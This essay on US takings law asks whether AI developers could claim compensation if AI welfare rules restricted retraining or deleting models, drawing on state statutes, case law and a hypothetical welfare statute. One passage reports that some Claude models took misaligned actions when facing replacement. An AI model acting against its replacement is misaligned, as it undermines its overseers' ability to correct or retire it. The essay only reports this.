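As of late 2026, no American legislature appeared to have passed an AI welfare rule, so developers had no equivalent of the surface mining act. They did have other signals. California and New York had regulated AI safety, the federal government had forced a company to withdraw two finished models, and some developers had published research on whether their systems could suffer. But four states had excluded AI from legal personhood.

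If Congress passed a welfare rule and a developer sued for compensation, the Federal Circuit would probably assess this evidence using Judge Dyk's three questions: whether the industry was highly regulated, whether the company knew of the problem that prompted the rule, and whether it could have anticipated the possibility of the rule.

### Safety rules and a forced withdrawal

The answer to the first question depends heavily on the date. A company that trained a large model in 2023 worked under general consumer and privacy law, with very little law about AI itself. SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. Both laws mainly require disclosure, and neither requires a license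 to train or run a model.

Federal policy has been mixed. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI" and created a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. A developer that invested the following month could argue it had good reason to expect fewer rules.

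In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

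The withdrawal is better evidence for the government than the two state laws are. It showed every developer that officials could take a finished model off the market for almost three weeks without any new legislation. But AI had nothing like the coal industry's comprehensive permit system by the end of 2026. A court might well find that AI had become a regulated industry without finding it highly regulated. It would have even less reason to find that the industry was highly regulated in 2023, when some of the data and methods behind today's models were already in use.

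### Does safety law make welfare law foreseeable?

The government would argue that a welfare rule only has to be a reasonably possible extension of existing law. The largest developers already have to explain how they assess their models for danger, and they know that officials may interrupt a release. Testing the same models for signs of suffering would add one more assessment.

Safety and welfare also overlap in at least one area, the preservation of retired models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, partly for safety reasons. In its tests, some Claude models took "misaligned actions" when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If keeping retired models makes current ones behave better, a legislature could require it under a safety law, and a welfare rule requiring the same thing would look less surprising.

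The developer would answer that a welfare rule has a different purpose from SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which protect people from AI. Under the pension cases, such a rule looks like a response to a new problem rather than stricter regulation of an old one. Even HUD's close supervision of its housing program did not make the ban on leaving the program foreseeable.

Which side has the better argument probably depends on the rule. A duty to run welfare tests or store old weights is close to what developers already do, so the government could plausibly call it an extension. Safety law gives almost no warning of a limit on retraining. It may even suggest the opposite, because developers retrain models partly to remove dangerous behavior, and a company that read SB 53 carefully would conclude that the state wanted more of this.

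### What companies have published about their own models

At least one developer would have the most trouble with Dyk's second question, about what the company knew. Anthropic began a research program on model welfare in April 2025. The system card (a technical document) that it published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 has a section on welfare. *When Science Fiction Becomes Enterprise Risk*, an article by the American law firm Akerman LLP, quotes the card at length. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain about whether or to what degree" ideas of wellbeing apply to Claude, but that it thought they might.

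Besides stating its uncertainty, Anthropic looked for signs of positive and negative emotion, internal conflict and emotional stability across thousands of test conversations, and interviewed three instances of the model before release. All three suggested that Claude deserved some moral weight, and their answers included requests for some form of memory, the ability to refuse interactions, and a voice in decisions about the model. Training shapes what a model says about itself, so these answers are poor evidence of what Claude is. They are still quite good evidence of what Anthropic knew, because the company asked the questions and published the replies.

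In some episodes Claude worked out that the answer to a math problem was 24 but kept writing 48, the wrong answer it had learned in training. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during these episodes and found patterns the company associated with panic and frustration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the *New York Times* that month that the company was "open to the idea" that its models could be conscious.

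Statements like these could count against Anthropic in a takings case, because the government could quote them to show that the company understood why a legislature might act.

Developers' statements about AI consciousness are weak evidence of how likely a new rule was. Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's welfare research, has put the chance that Claude is conscious at 15%, but the relevant figure is the chance that a legislature will restrict how owners treat their models. That chance could be lower because legislators may not care, or higher because they may mistakenly believe a model is conscious and act on it.

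If candor about welfare weakens a company's later claims, its lawyers have a reason to discourage the research or keep it private. The damage may be limited, because the expectations factor depends on what a reasonable investor would have expected, and other developers can read Anthropic's system cards. Akerman also quotes OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who disclosed that the company has an internal discussion channel on AI welfare, and reports that Google DeepMind has advertised for researchers on machine consciousness. Even a developer that published nothing would find it hard to claim that the subject had never come up in its industry. But Dyk asked what the particular company knew, so silence might still help it somewhat.

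Anthropic already preserves weights, as it has promised to do, so a law requiring this would cost it very little, which would weaken a claim of economic loss. The company could correctly object that it had kept the freedom to change its policy, but the value of that freedom would be hard to prove.

### A law firm's warning about stranded assets

Akerman wrote its article for companies that use AI rather than those that build it. It takes no position on whether AI is conscious, but it warns that if regulators or the public come to treat AI systems as having moral status, "trillions of dollars of AI assets and infrastructure" could become hard to use. It compares this to the European Union's privacy law, which companies had to obey whether or not their executives cared about privacy.

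A law firm's warning is weak legal notice because the firm has no power to make the rule it predicts, and firms that sell advice about risk have a reason to find risks. But the warning is more specific than general public awareness because it describes a loss of value from welfare regulation, which is what a takings plaintiff would complain about. In *Anaheim Gardens*, the 1991 buyer lost partly because it was a sophisticated investor, and companies that spend billions on AI employ lawyers who read such warnings.

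Akerman LLP's article advises companies to write contracts that settle who bears the loss if new rules restrict a model's use. This advice could matter more than the article's prediction, because a developer that signed a contract in 2027 allocating the cost of a future welfare law would have trouble arguing in court in 2031 that no reasonable investor had foreseen such a law.

de Bra (2024) argues in *Takings and Homeowners' Expectations in Times of Rapid Climate Change* that courts should look at how insurers, banks and investors respond to climate risk when they decide what a homeowner could reasonably expect. By analogy, it would help the government defend against developers' takings claims if insurers began excluding losses from AI welfare rules or lenders began asking about them. But developers have so far seen only a few research programs and some articles, which is weaker notice than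 homeowners got from seeing hurricanes destroy houses and insurers leave Florida.

de Bra also wants expectations to change over time, where current law mostly fixes them at the date of purchase. That change would help the government a great deal, because it could use a system card from 2026 against a claim over a model trained in 2024. Courts have not generally accepted it. Under the approach in *Monsanto*, what a company learned later does not undo an expectation it had when it acted.

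### What the exclusion statutes provide

Developers have also heard from state legislatures that want to deny AI any legal standing. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counted bills to do this in 12 states since 2022. Four had become law by September 2026. The bills share a purpose but differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to rely on them.

| State | Status | Effect on personhood | Position on sentience |
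|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law, 2022 | Forbids granting personhood to AI | None |
| North Dakota | Law, 2023 | Leaves AI out of the definition of "person" | None |
| Utah | Law, 2024 | Forbids courts, agencies and the legislature to grant or recognize AI personhood | None |
| Tennessee | Law, 2026 | Leaves AI, software and machines out of the definition of "person" | None in the official summary |
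| Missouri | Bill | Forbids recognizing AI as a person | Declares all AI systems non-sentient |
| Ohio | Bill | Limits AI's legal status | Declares that no AI system is conscious or self-aware |

Idaho's law is one short section, the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), under which AI, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho." According to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), the governor signed it on March 31, 2022. ChatGPT came out eight months later.

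The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) does less, since it only changes the definition of "person" in the state's code. An early draft of the bill would have denied AI personhood and "any right personhood entails", but legislators dropped that language. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, doesn't count the law as a ban because it governs how courts read a word and does not stop anyone from granting AI a legal status.

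Tennessee's law seems to be of the same type. The official summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy mentions only the word "person", but the law firm Orrick says the law also excludes AI from "human being," "life" and "natural person". In the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors described a bill that included at least two of those terms. On either account, the law defines terms and doesn't change an owner's duties.

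The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) goes furthest. It forbids any "governmental entity," including the legislature, from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI. It defines legal personhood as the "legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another kind of person, so a developer might argue that it rules out giving an AI system any legal protection.

That reading is hard to accept, because the same list includes nonhuman animals, and Utah did not legalize animal cruelty in 2024. Liebman's account of the debates also counts against it. Representative Norm Thurston supported the bill, arguing that the state could already ensure that people treated animals humanely, while personhood would bring complications such as guardianship. Senator Michael Kennedy thought the legislature could even give the Great Salt Lake substantive rights without making it a person.

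A personhood ban and an AI welfare rule can therefore coexist if the rule puts a duty on the owner and lets a public official enforce it. A rule that let a guardian sue in the model's own name would probably conflict with Utah's law. It might also conflict with Idaho's, which is in the part of the code about who can be a party to a lawsuit.

Declarations of non-sentience would create a more serious conflict. Missouri's *HB 1746* would declare AI systems non-sentient "for all purposes under State law". If a scientific panel then found that a model was probably sentient, its finding could not trigger a welfare duty in Missouri unless the legislature repealed or amended the declaration. Ohio and Wisconsin have considered similar language. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 to pass what *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, in The Regulatory Review, calls an AI consciousness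 bill. None of these had become law by September.

### The challenge to Utah's law

Utah's statute has faced one lawsuit, from people who want more rights for nonhumans. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, sued with Utah lawyer Joel Ban in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) called the law vague and unconstitutional on its face. According to Davis, in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, the main argument was that judges develop the common law and the legislature cannot order them to reach a particular conclusion.

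The Utah Attorney General's Office replied in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof* (2025) that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. According to Liebman, the trial court dismissed the case that May because it was not one a court could decide. *The Regulatory Review* described the case as pending a year later, but Liebman cites the dismissal order. The court did not rule on the law's validity, so a developer relying on it still faces some risk that a court will strike it down.

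### Is an exclusion statute a promise to owners?

An exclusion statute limits how courts and agencies may classify an AI system. It does not mention deleting, retraining or using a model, so it leaves open what the owner may do to it. Monsanto, by contrast, had a claim for data it submitted under a specific, express guarantee. Developers would have a similar claim if an exclusion statute counted as a promise and a later welfare rule broke it.

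The best evidence for a promise comes from Idaho. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, supported the bill as a way to protect property rights, including the right "to own and control animals, natural resources and technology". The sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, told a committee that the agriculture industry had raised the issue with her because it worried that animal personhood would hurt its business. So some supporters wanted to protect owners, but an advocacy group's reasons are not part of the statute, and the owners Nichols had in mind were mostly farmers, who already had to obey cruelty laws.

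Another, more general obstacle is that one legislature normally cannot stop the next from changing an ordinary statute. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway* (1985), the Supreme Court explained that it presumes a law sets policy only until lawmakers decide otherwise, and creates no contractual or vested rights unless the legislature clearly intended it to. Utah's law, for example, forbids even the legislature to grant AI personhood, but a majority in any later session could repeal that ban.

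Investors in Jersey City, New Jersey, had a much better argument and still lost. In 2015 the city passed an ordinance legalizing short-term rentals, the first in the state. The mayor promoted it in a press release and an article, and described companies in the "sharing economy" as the future. Gennadiy Nekrilov and four others invested in short-term rentals. Two of them bought two properties, spent $100,000 on renovations and signed seventeen long-term leases so they could sublet to short-term guests. Another investor and his mother spent about $383,000 on renovations.

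In 2019, after the mayor fell out with Airbnb, the city reversed its policy. It limited most rentals in homes without a resident owner to 60 nights a year and banned short-term subletting by tenants. Tenants who were already subletting could continue until their leases ended or until January 2021, whichever came first.

In *Gennadiy Nekrilov v. City of Jersey City* (2022), Chief Judge Michael Chagares of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected the investors' takings claim. The investors argued that a government takes property when it encourages an investment and then undermines it. Chagares agreed that the city had told them their businesses were welcome, but he did not think this made it reasonable to expect to run them forever without new restrictions. *Monsanto* was different because the government there had given "explicit assurance[s]".

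He also noted that the 2015 ordinance barred rentals from disrupting the residential character of a neighborhood and required a license for anyone offering more than five units. An investor who read these terms should have seen that the city cared about housing and might do more to protect it. Quoting an earlier case about taxis, he added that owners should expect change even when their property gets its value from the regulation itself.

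The expectations factor did not decide the case alone, and the trial judge had called it a closer question than the others. The trial court estimated that the investors stood to lose roughly 50% to 66% of their rental revenue, but they had not shown that their properties were worth less. The ordinance was also a general zoning rule. The decision is binding only in the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands.

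Even so, the Jersey City case is bad news for a developer that relies on an exclusion statute. The city had legalized the very business the investors entered and had advertised the fact, whereas no exclusion statute authorizes any particular use of an AI model. The developer can make one argument the investors couldn't, because the exclusion statutes have no exceptions and no expiry date, as Tony Rost complains in *The Regulatory Review*, while the city's ordinance contained limits that hinted at stricter ones. That makes the statutes firmer statements of policy, but they still don't address what owners may do.

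A more specific act by an official could change the result. Chagares discussed *Kaiser Aetna*, a 1979 Supreme Court case in which the owner of a private pond got permission to connect it to navigable water. When the government later demanded public access to the pond, the Court held that it would have to pay. The official's consent could not bind the government, but it had helped create expectations important enough to require compensation. If a state agency approved a company's plan to retrain a particular model, and the company spent heavily because of that approval, it would have a stronger claim than one based on Idaho's statute.

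### What the statutes show without being promises

Even a statute that does not count as a promise can affect what an investor should have foreseen. If Missouri enacted its declaration in 2027 and a developer trained a model there in 2028, the law in force would have contradicted the factual basis for a welfare rule. The developer could reasonably argue that such a rule seemed less likely in Missouri than in a state with no declaration.

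The government would reply that legislatures rarely ban things nobody expects. When asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for nonhumans, Nichols said no and called her bill "proactive". Her answer shows that lawmakers saw the possibility, which supports the government on awareness. It supports the government less on foreseeability, because the legislature considered the possibility and voted against it. A personhood ban is weaker evidence for the developer than a declaration of non-sentience, since it puts AI in the same legal category as animals, whose owners have long had welfare duties.

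States could remove much of this uncertainty by saying when they will reconsider the question. Rost's proposal in The Regulatory Review would have exclusion laws expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or require a review if a body such as the National Academies certifies a major change in scientific opinion. A developer could not easily treat a law with either clause as the state's final answer.

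The exclusion states have not promised to leave AI otherwise unregulated, either. A Utah state office lets companies test AI under special oversight while it studies where more rules are needed, and lawmakers there expect to regulate further (Banta, 2026, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*). In May 2026, less than a month after passing its exclusion statute, Tennessee passed a law that orders a study of AI by January 31, 2027 (FastDemocracy). That law began as the bill that could have made it a felony to train some AI companions. Its purpose was to protect human users, but a developer that followed its progress would have learned that Tennessee was willing to consider limits on training.

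Which government the developer is suing also matters. Tennessee's statute is some evidence of what Tennessee would do, but much weaker evidence of what Congress or California would do. California has no exclusion statute, and several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. A developer suing either of those governments could use the four state laws only to show that many legislators opposed legal standing for AI, and the government could respond by citing the developer's own research.

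## A conditional AI welfare statute, worked through

None of the signals that AI developers had received by late 2026 described a particular restriction and the finding that would bring it into force. A statute could do both. The one examined here is hypothetical. Congress passes it in 2027, so claims for compensation would probably end up in the Federal Circuit. Its main terms are:

- A new federal AI Welfare Panel, made up of scientists, reviews the main classes of AI system every two years.
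- The panel applies criteria that Congress has written into the statute.
- If the panel finds that a class meets the criteria, owners of systems in that class acquire duties, which grow with the strength of the evidence.
- The systems remain their owners' property, and a federal agency enforces the duties.

Until the panel makes such a finding, developers owe nothing.

### Duties that grow with the evidence

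Congress could borrow its scale of duties from *When Should We Protect AI?* (Mikeda, 2026), which rates a system on five features: phenomenal consciousness (whether there is anything it is like to be the system), the capacity to feel good or bad, awareness of its own processing, a sense of itself over time, and agency. Each feature has three thresholds of evidence, and the combined ratings place the system at one of five stages. The last column below, which estimates what an owner might lose, is not from Mikeda.

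| Stage | Evidence | Duties | Possible loss to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Ordinary engineering ethics | None |
| 1 | Some evidence of consciousness | Document design decisions; avoid gratuitous harm | Staff time |
| 2 | Also some self-awareness | Welfare monitoring, ethical review, transparency | Staff time and some delay |
| 3 | Also a sense of self over time and agency, with at least one feature at the second threshold | Consent requirements for modifications; protection of continuity | Freedom to retrain or delete |
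| 4 | Strong evidence on several features | Full precautionary treatment; consideration of legal protection | Possibly most commercial uses |

Serious takings claims would probably begin at Stage 3. The duties at Stages 1 and 2 resemble the paperwork that many industries already do. Mikeda puts two current products at Stage 1: Replika, a companion chatbot, and OpenClaw, an agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer.

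Congress could not copy the scale unchanged, because Mikeda calls the thresholds provisional and offers two ways to combine the five ratings. The table and the hypothetical statute use the nested method, in which the other features count only if there is some evidence of consciousness. The other method counts each feature separately, so very strong evidence of agency alone would put a system at Stage 4. Under that method, three features at the lowest threshold should mean Stage 2. OpenClaw seems to have three, yet Mikeda leaves it at Stage 1. If the scale were law, a developer's lawyers would emphasize that discrepancy.

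*Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025) proposes a different, five-tier scale. The lowest of a system's scores for consciousness, self-awareness and agency determines its tier. Protections like those in animal welfare law start at Tier 3, and the system remains property through Tier 4. Leaving the system with its owner helps the government by avoiding a physical appropriation. But the lowest-score rule makes the expensive duties harder to trigger, so developers could argue that they had less reason to expect them.

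The scientific review clause that Rost proposed in The Regulatory Review for exclusion statutes is a milder trigger. Investors would learn from it that the law might change, but not what the new law would require of them.

### Three models under one statute

Suppose a company trains three models of the same class, in 2026, 2029 and 2032. In 2031 the panel makes a Stage 3 finding about that class. The company can no longer freely retrain or delete any of the three, and it sues over each of them.

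| Model | What the company knew | Closest case | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | No statute | *Maritrans* | Good on expectations, but the loss is probably small |
| 2029 | The duties and the trigger | *Appolo Fuels* | Weak |
| 2032 | The duties were already in force | *Monsanto*, on data submitted after 1978 | Very weak |

Maritrans carried oil along the American coast, mostly in single-hull barges. In 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Congress required double hulls and set a date by which the owner of each existing barge had to convert or retire it. Barges that might have worked for 60 years now had between 5 and 25. In *Maritrans Inc. v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit accepted that the company could reasonably have expected to use the barges for their whole working lives, but Maritrans still lost. The law had reduced the value of the eight barges at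 issue by only 13.1%, and it applied to the whole industry. Maritrans had also sold five of the eight for nearly their original cost.

The court also refused to look only at the years after each barge's retirement date, when Maritrans said it would lose everything. If a court treated the 2026 model the same way, it would count the money the model earned before 2031. Most models leave the market within about two years, so this one might have little value left by 2031. The company would have a better claim for data and methods from 2026 that it was still using.

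The government's best precedent against the 2026 claim is the Federal Circuit's *Lloyd A. Good, Jr. v. United States* (1999). Good bought 40 acres in the Florida Keys in 1973, shortly before Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. He obtained three federal permits to fill wetlands there. The government later listed a marsh rabbit and a rice rat as endangered, and in 1994 it refused him a permit because of them. Good argued that he could not have expected a refusal under a law that did not exist when he bought the land. The court called this "not entirely unreasonable" but ruled against him because of the regulatory climate in 1973 and the growing public concern for the environment since then.

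The government could argue that if the general climate gave Good enough notice, growing concern about AI welfare gave developers enough notice in 2026. But Good already needed a federal permit when he bought his land in 1973, officials had refused such permits on environmental grounds, and his purchase contract mentioned the difficulty of getting one. No developer in 2026 needed permission to retrain a model. The Federal Circuit also decided Good's case on expectations alone, two years before *Palazzolo*. A court today would be more likely to weigh the other factors as well.

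The company trained the 2029 model under a statute that described the duties and the finding that would trigger them. Appolo Fuels was in the same position when it acquired its coal leases. The government would have to show that a finding was reasonably possible. It could cite a survey of 582 AI researchers described in The Regulatory Review. The researchers' median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The company could reply that the researchers were not asked whether a panel would put the company's class of system at Stage 3.

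The graduated scale helps the government. If the panel had made a Stage 2 finding in 2028, the company would have trained the 2029 model knowing that its class was one step from the expensive duties. But the notice would cover only those duties. If Congress amended the statute in 2031 to ban commercial use of the model, the company could fairly say it had not been warned of a ban.

The company behind the 2032 model knew exactly what the law required and went ahead, as Monsanto did when it submitted data after 1978. The government might even argue, as in *McCutchen*, that the company never had the right it says it lost. The company could still argue that the law was too extreme to be reasonable, no matter when Congress passed it. If the panel moved the class up to Stage 4 in 2035, the 2032 model would be in the same position for the new duties as the 2029 model was for the old ones.

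### A bill or an announcement instead

The barge case also involved a proposal that never became law. In 1980 the Coast Guard proposed requiring double hulls on existing vessels. A National Academy of Sciences study completed in 1981 effectively ended the discussion, and the Coast Guard withdrew the proposal in 1982. Maritrans bought its fleet in 1987. The government argued that the company should have anticipated the 1990 law.

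The trial judge in *Maritrans, Inc. v. United States* (Court of Federal Claims, 1999) disagreed. He found that no lender, underwriter, accountant or law firm that assessed the company's risks had foreseen the requirement. The government had shown only that the law was "theoretically predictable", but it needed to show that the law was "reasonably foreseeable". The Federal Circuit later left his finding about expectations in place, although it reversed his ruling that most of the claims were premature.

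A failed bill could therefore be worse for the government than no bill. After 1982, people in the shipping industry could say that officials had considered double hulls and dropped the idea. If Congress considered the hypothetical statute in 2027 and voted it down, a developer could say the same about AI welfare duties. A pending bill gives better notice, especially if it is detailed and likely to pass, but its sponsor can't know whether it will pass.

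An announcement gives even less notice, although it is also hard to sue over. In June 2008 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned people about certain tomatoes during a salmonella outbreak, then withdrew the warning in July. Growers in Florida and Georgia sued for a taking, saying the warnings had destroyed their market. The Federal Circuit ruled against them in *DiMare Fresh, Inc. v. United States* (2015) because the warnings had not changed their right to sell tomatoes. If a senator's speech about AI sentience lowered an AI company's share price, the company would have an even weaker case.

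Enacting a rule does not necessarily expose the government to an immediate takings claim. The FDA once issued rules that would have banned cigarette sales from most vending machines, but the Supreme Court held them invalid before anyone enforced them. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the Federal Circuit's *Brubaker Amusement Co. v. United States* (2002), the machines' owners could not recover for a temporary taking because the rules were never enforced. Owners would be in a similar position under a conditional AI welfare statute whose condition was never met.

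### What the notice might be worth

A simple formula gives the government's exposure, meaning the compensation it should expect to pay if the panel makes a finding:

Exposure = market value at the trigger × share of value lost × chance that the owner wins

Suppose that in 2031 developers own $50 million of assets from before the statute and $600 million of newer ones, and that the duties destroy 60% of the value of both. Without an early statute, owners have a 10% chance of winning a takings claim. With one, the chance falls to 3% for the newer assets and stays at 10% for the older ones. All of these figures are invented. No study has measured how much notice reduces an owner's chance of winning.

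| Situation | Older assets | Newer assets | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early statute | $50 million | $600 million | $39 million |
| Early statute | $50 million | $600 million | $13.8 million |
| Early statute, and owners build $420 million of extra assets first | $470 million | $600 million | $39 million |
| Early statute, and owners build $420 million of the same assets sooner | $470 million | $180 million | $31.4 million |

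In the second row, the older assets account for $3 million and the newer ones for $10.8 million. Notice saves the government $25.2 million, mostly because nearly all of the value is in newer assets. That assumption is fairly realistic for AI models, which developers replace quickly, but it would be a poor one for land.

In the third row, owners respond to news of the statute by creating extra assets before it passes, and the saving disappears once the older assets reach $470 million. In the fourth row, they only bring forward projects they would have built anyway, so the total stays at $650 million and the government still saves about $7.6 million.

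The saving depends heavily on the guess about how much notice weakens claims. If an early statute cut claimants' chance of winning only to 8%, it would save $7.2 million. The figures also assume that the panel makes a finding. If there is a 20% chance of that, the $25.2 million saving is worth about $5 million in 2027, before any discount for the delay. Congress would have to weigh that against the cost of defending any lawsuit the statute immediately provoked, which the government would pay even if the panel never made a finding.

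### The rush to act before a rule applies

Economists have measured this kind of rush among landowners. The Endangered Species Act works much like a conditional rule, because it restricts how owners may use their land once a protected animal lives there. An owner can avoid the restriction by making the land unsuitable for the animal before it arrives.

The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, studied more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. Owners were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger, when woodpeckers lived nearby. For a 50-year-old stand, the chance of harvest over the period was 44.1% with no woodpeckers within 15 miles and 50.9% where there were many. In the region with the most woodpeckers, this extra cutting removed about 5% of their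 potential habitat.

An announcement can have the same effect. In 2006, wildlife officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat there. The map had not yet restricted anyone, but Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes owners cutting down mature pines in response. The town issued 368 timber-cutting permits within months, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*.

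*Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) found a similar effect near Tucson, Arizona, where the government was deciding which land to designate as habitat for a small owl. The paper compared more than 60,000 plots and estimated that owners developed the designated land about a year earlier than similar land elsewhere. It called these results preliminary.

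Their model explains why. An owner who can build at cost C does best to wait until the finished project would be worth some larger amount, V*, because waiting reveals whether prices will rise or fall. If the owner might lose the right to build at any moment, waiting becomes more expensive. In the model:

V* = C × β / (β − 1)

Here β rises with the annual risk of losing the right, and also depends on the interest rate and on price growth and volatility. Suppose interest is 8% and prices grow by an average of 2% a year with a volatility of 20%. With no risk of a new rule, β is 2, so an owner whose project costs $100 million to build waits until it would be worth $200 million. A 10% annual risk raises β to 3, and the owner builds at $150 million.

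AI developers have less reason than landowners to hurry. A landowner who finishes a house avoids the habitat rules, but the hypothetical statute imposes the same duties on owners of older and newer models. Training a model early only improves its owner's chance of compensation. With the invented figures above, moving a $100 million asset from the newer group to the older one adds $4.2 million to the owner's expected compensation, but only if the panel makes a finding. That is probably too little to justify training a model before the company is ready. The incentive would be much stronger if Congress exempted older models.

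Any models that developers rushed to finish would also lose value before the trigger. If a model's value halves every year, models worth $470 million in 2031 would have been worth about $7.5 billion in 2027. A rush is therefore much more likely to cancel the saving if the finding comes within a year or two of enactment, or if the assets are datasets that keep their value.

Deletion is a more serious problem. A developer that expects a Stage 3 finding can avoid the duty to preserve a model by deleting it first, as the forest owners avoided restrictions by cutting their trees. The developer might also leave persistent memory and self-monitoring out of new models, since Mikeda notes that adding them moves a system toward the first thresholds. If those features make a system more likely to suffer, leaving them out would serve the statute's purpose. But a developer could also train a model to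 hide the signs the panel looks for, which would leave the model with the same interests and no protection.

### Design choices

Specific criteria give better notice than vague ones, because a developer can compare them with its own plans. They also make it harder to claim that the statute is too vague to follow. But they can make a takings claim ripe sooner. The Federal Circuit let Maritrans sue over barges it was still using because the law fixed every retirement date and left officials no discretion. If the criteria were so precise that a model obviously met them in 2027, its owner might argue that its claim was ripe for the same reason. The hypothetical statute reduces this risk by requiring the panel's finding first. Since the science will change, Congress could let the panel revise the criteria, although a revision would give notice only to people who invested after it.

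How much notice the statute gives investors depends partly on who makes the finding. If a scientific panel must act on the evidence, investors can try to predict its decision. If Congress reserved the decision for itself, the statute would add little to what everyone already knows, which is that Congress may pass a law, and it would give developers almost nothing to sue over. Giving an agency head discretion to act falls somewhere in between. The National Academies would have more authority with the public than a new panel. But it is a private organization, and Congress generally can't let a private group impose binding duties, so developers would have an extra argument for suing immediately unless a federal agency had to review and adopt its findings.

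Suppose the statute includes a grace period, so that the limits on use begin two years after the finding. The delay would reduce developers' losses and give anyone who trains a model during those years an exact date for when the limits begin. The statute would still be hard to challenge in 2027, because nobody would know whether the two years would ever start. But once the panel made its finding, the dates would be fixed and, under *Maritrans*, owners could probably sue at once.

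Owners might also have to sue within a time limit that starts when the statute passes, not when it takes effect. The Federal Circuit relied on a case about billboards in Raleigh, North Carolina, whose owner had five and a half years to remove them. The owner sued about a month after that period ended, and a federal appeals court held that the three-year limit for suing had started when the city passed the ordinance. The Florida court in Basford's case took the opposite view of a similar delay. Because courts disagree, a careful owner would sue without waiting for the statute to take effect.

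The duty not to delete a model should have no grace period. List and colleagues point out that if owners know the exact day on which they may lose a right, they have no reason to act before the last day. With a two-year grace period, developers would know exactly how long they could keep a model before deleting it. The ban on deletion would have to begin on the day of the finding, and developers could still delete their models before then.

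**A compensation procedure.** Musser recommends giving AI companies a way to claim compensation without first going to court. In *Philip Morris*, the First Circuit struck down the whole Massachusetts disclosure law, which had no such procedure. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system in which pesticide companies went to arbitration before going to court. The procedure does not give companies more notice, but it makes an immediate suit less likely to block the statute. It matters most for a state law, because owners already have a court that hears claims against the United States.

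Compensation might also reduce the rush to delete models. Lueck and Michael report that legal and economic scholars blame habitat destruction on the lack of payment to landowners. A developer that expected the government to cover the cost of storing a retired model would have less reason to erase it. But if Congress paid only for models that existed before enactment, it would reward developers for hurrying to train models before then. Congress could instead use the date the bill was introduced as the cutoff.

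A developer might object that it had already begun training by then. The law-journal article *Investment-Backed Expectations* explains that, in similar cases, land law lets owners finish a project after the rules change if they have spent heavily on it in good-faith reliance on a government act. But a developer that needed no permit to train its model would have no government act to rely on.

The statute could include a disclaimer that neither Congress nor the panel promises to leave any system unregulated, and that a finding in a developer's favor may change. That would make it hard for a developer to claim the kind of guarantee that protected the data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978. The disclaimer would have little effect on an immediate suit, and it can't make every later restriction reasonable.

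A promise not to add restrictions later can still be worth making. In 1995 the government began offering Safe Harbor agreements to landowners with woodpeckers on their property. Owners who protected the birds already there would face no further restrictions. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early timber cutting in data from the 1990s. These agreements may be part of the reason, although the government had also reduced how much land owners had to protect. Congress could offer AI developers a similar agreement, under which a company that preserved its retired models now would owe no further duties toward them later. If Congress then imposed such duties anyway, it should expect to owe the company compensation.

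### Objections

Some critics would say the statute is still too vague to count as notice. The trial judge in *Maritrans* discounted evidence of earlier maritime rules as "loosely connected considerations", and a court might say the same about a scale of duties based on disputed theories of consciousness. The objection is right about Stage 4, because a developer that reads "full precautionary treatment" cannot tell whether it will have to give up some of its customers or all of them. The objection is weaker for Stage 3, where Congress could list the kinds of retraining that need approval and say how long an owner must keep a model's weights. The statute would give better notice if it left out Stage 4 and any other duty that Congress cannot yet describe.

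A trigger may also lose its force as a warning if nobody uses it. For example, according to the official notes to Britain's *Animal Welfare Act 2006* (2006), the Act covers only vertebrates, but ministers can add invertebrates if scientific evidence satisfies them that these animals can suffer. The separate *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* (2022) recognizes octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient. Yet in December 2023 *The legal protection of sentient invertebrates* (2024) still discussed whether it was time to extend the 2006 Act to them. A company that kept crabs could have concluded that ministers would not use their power, even after Parliament had accepted the science.

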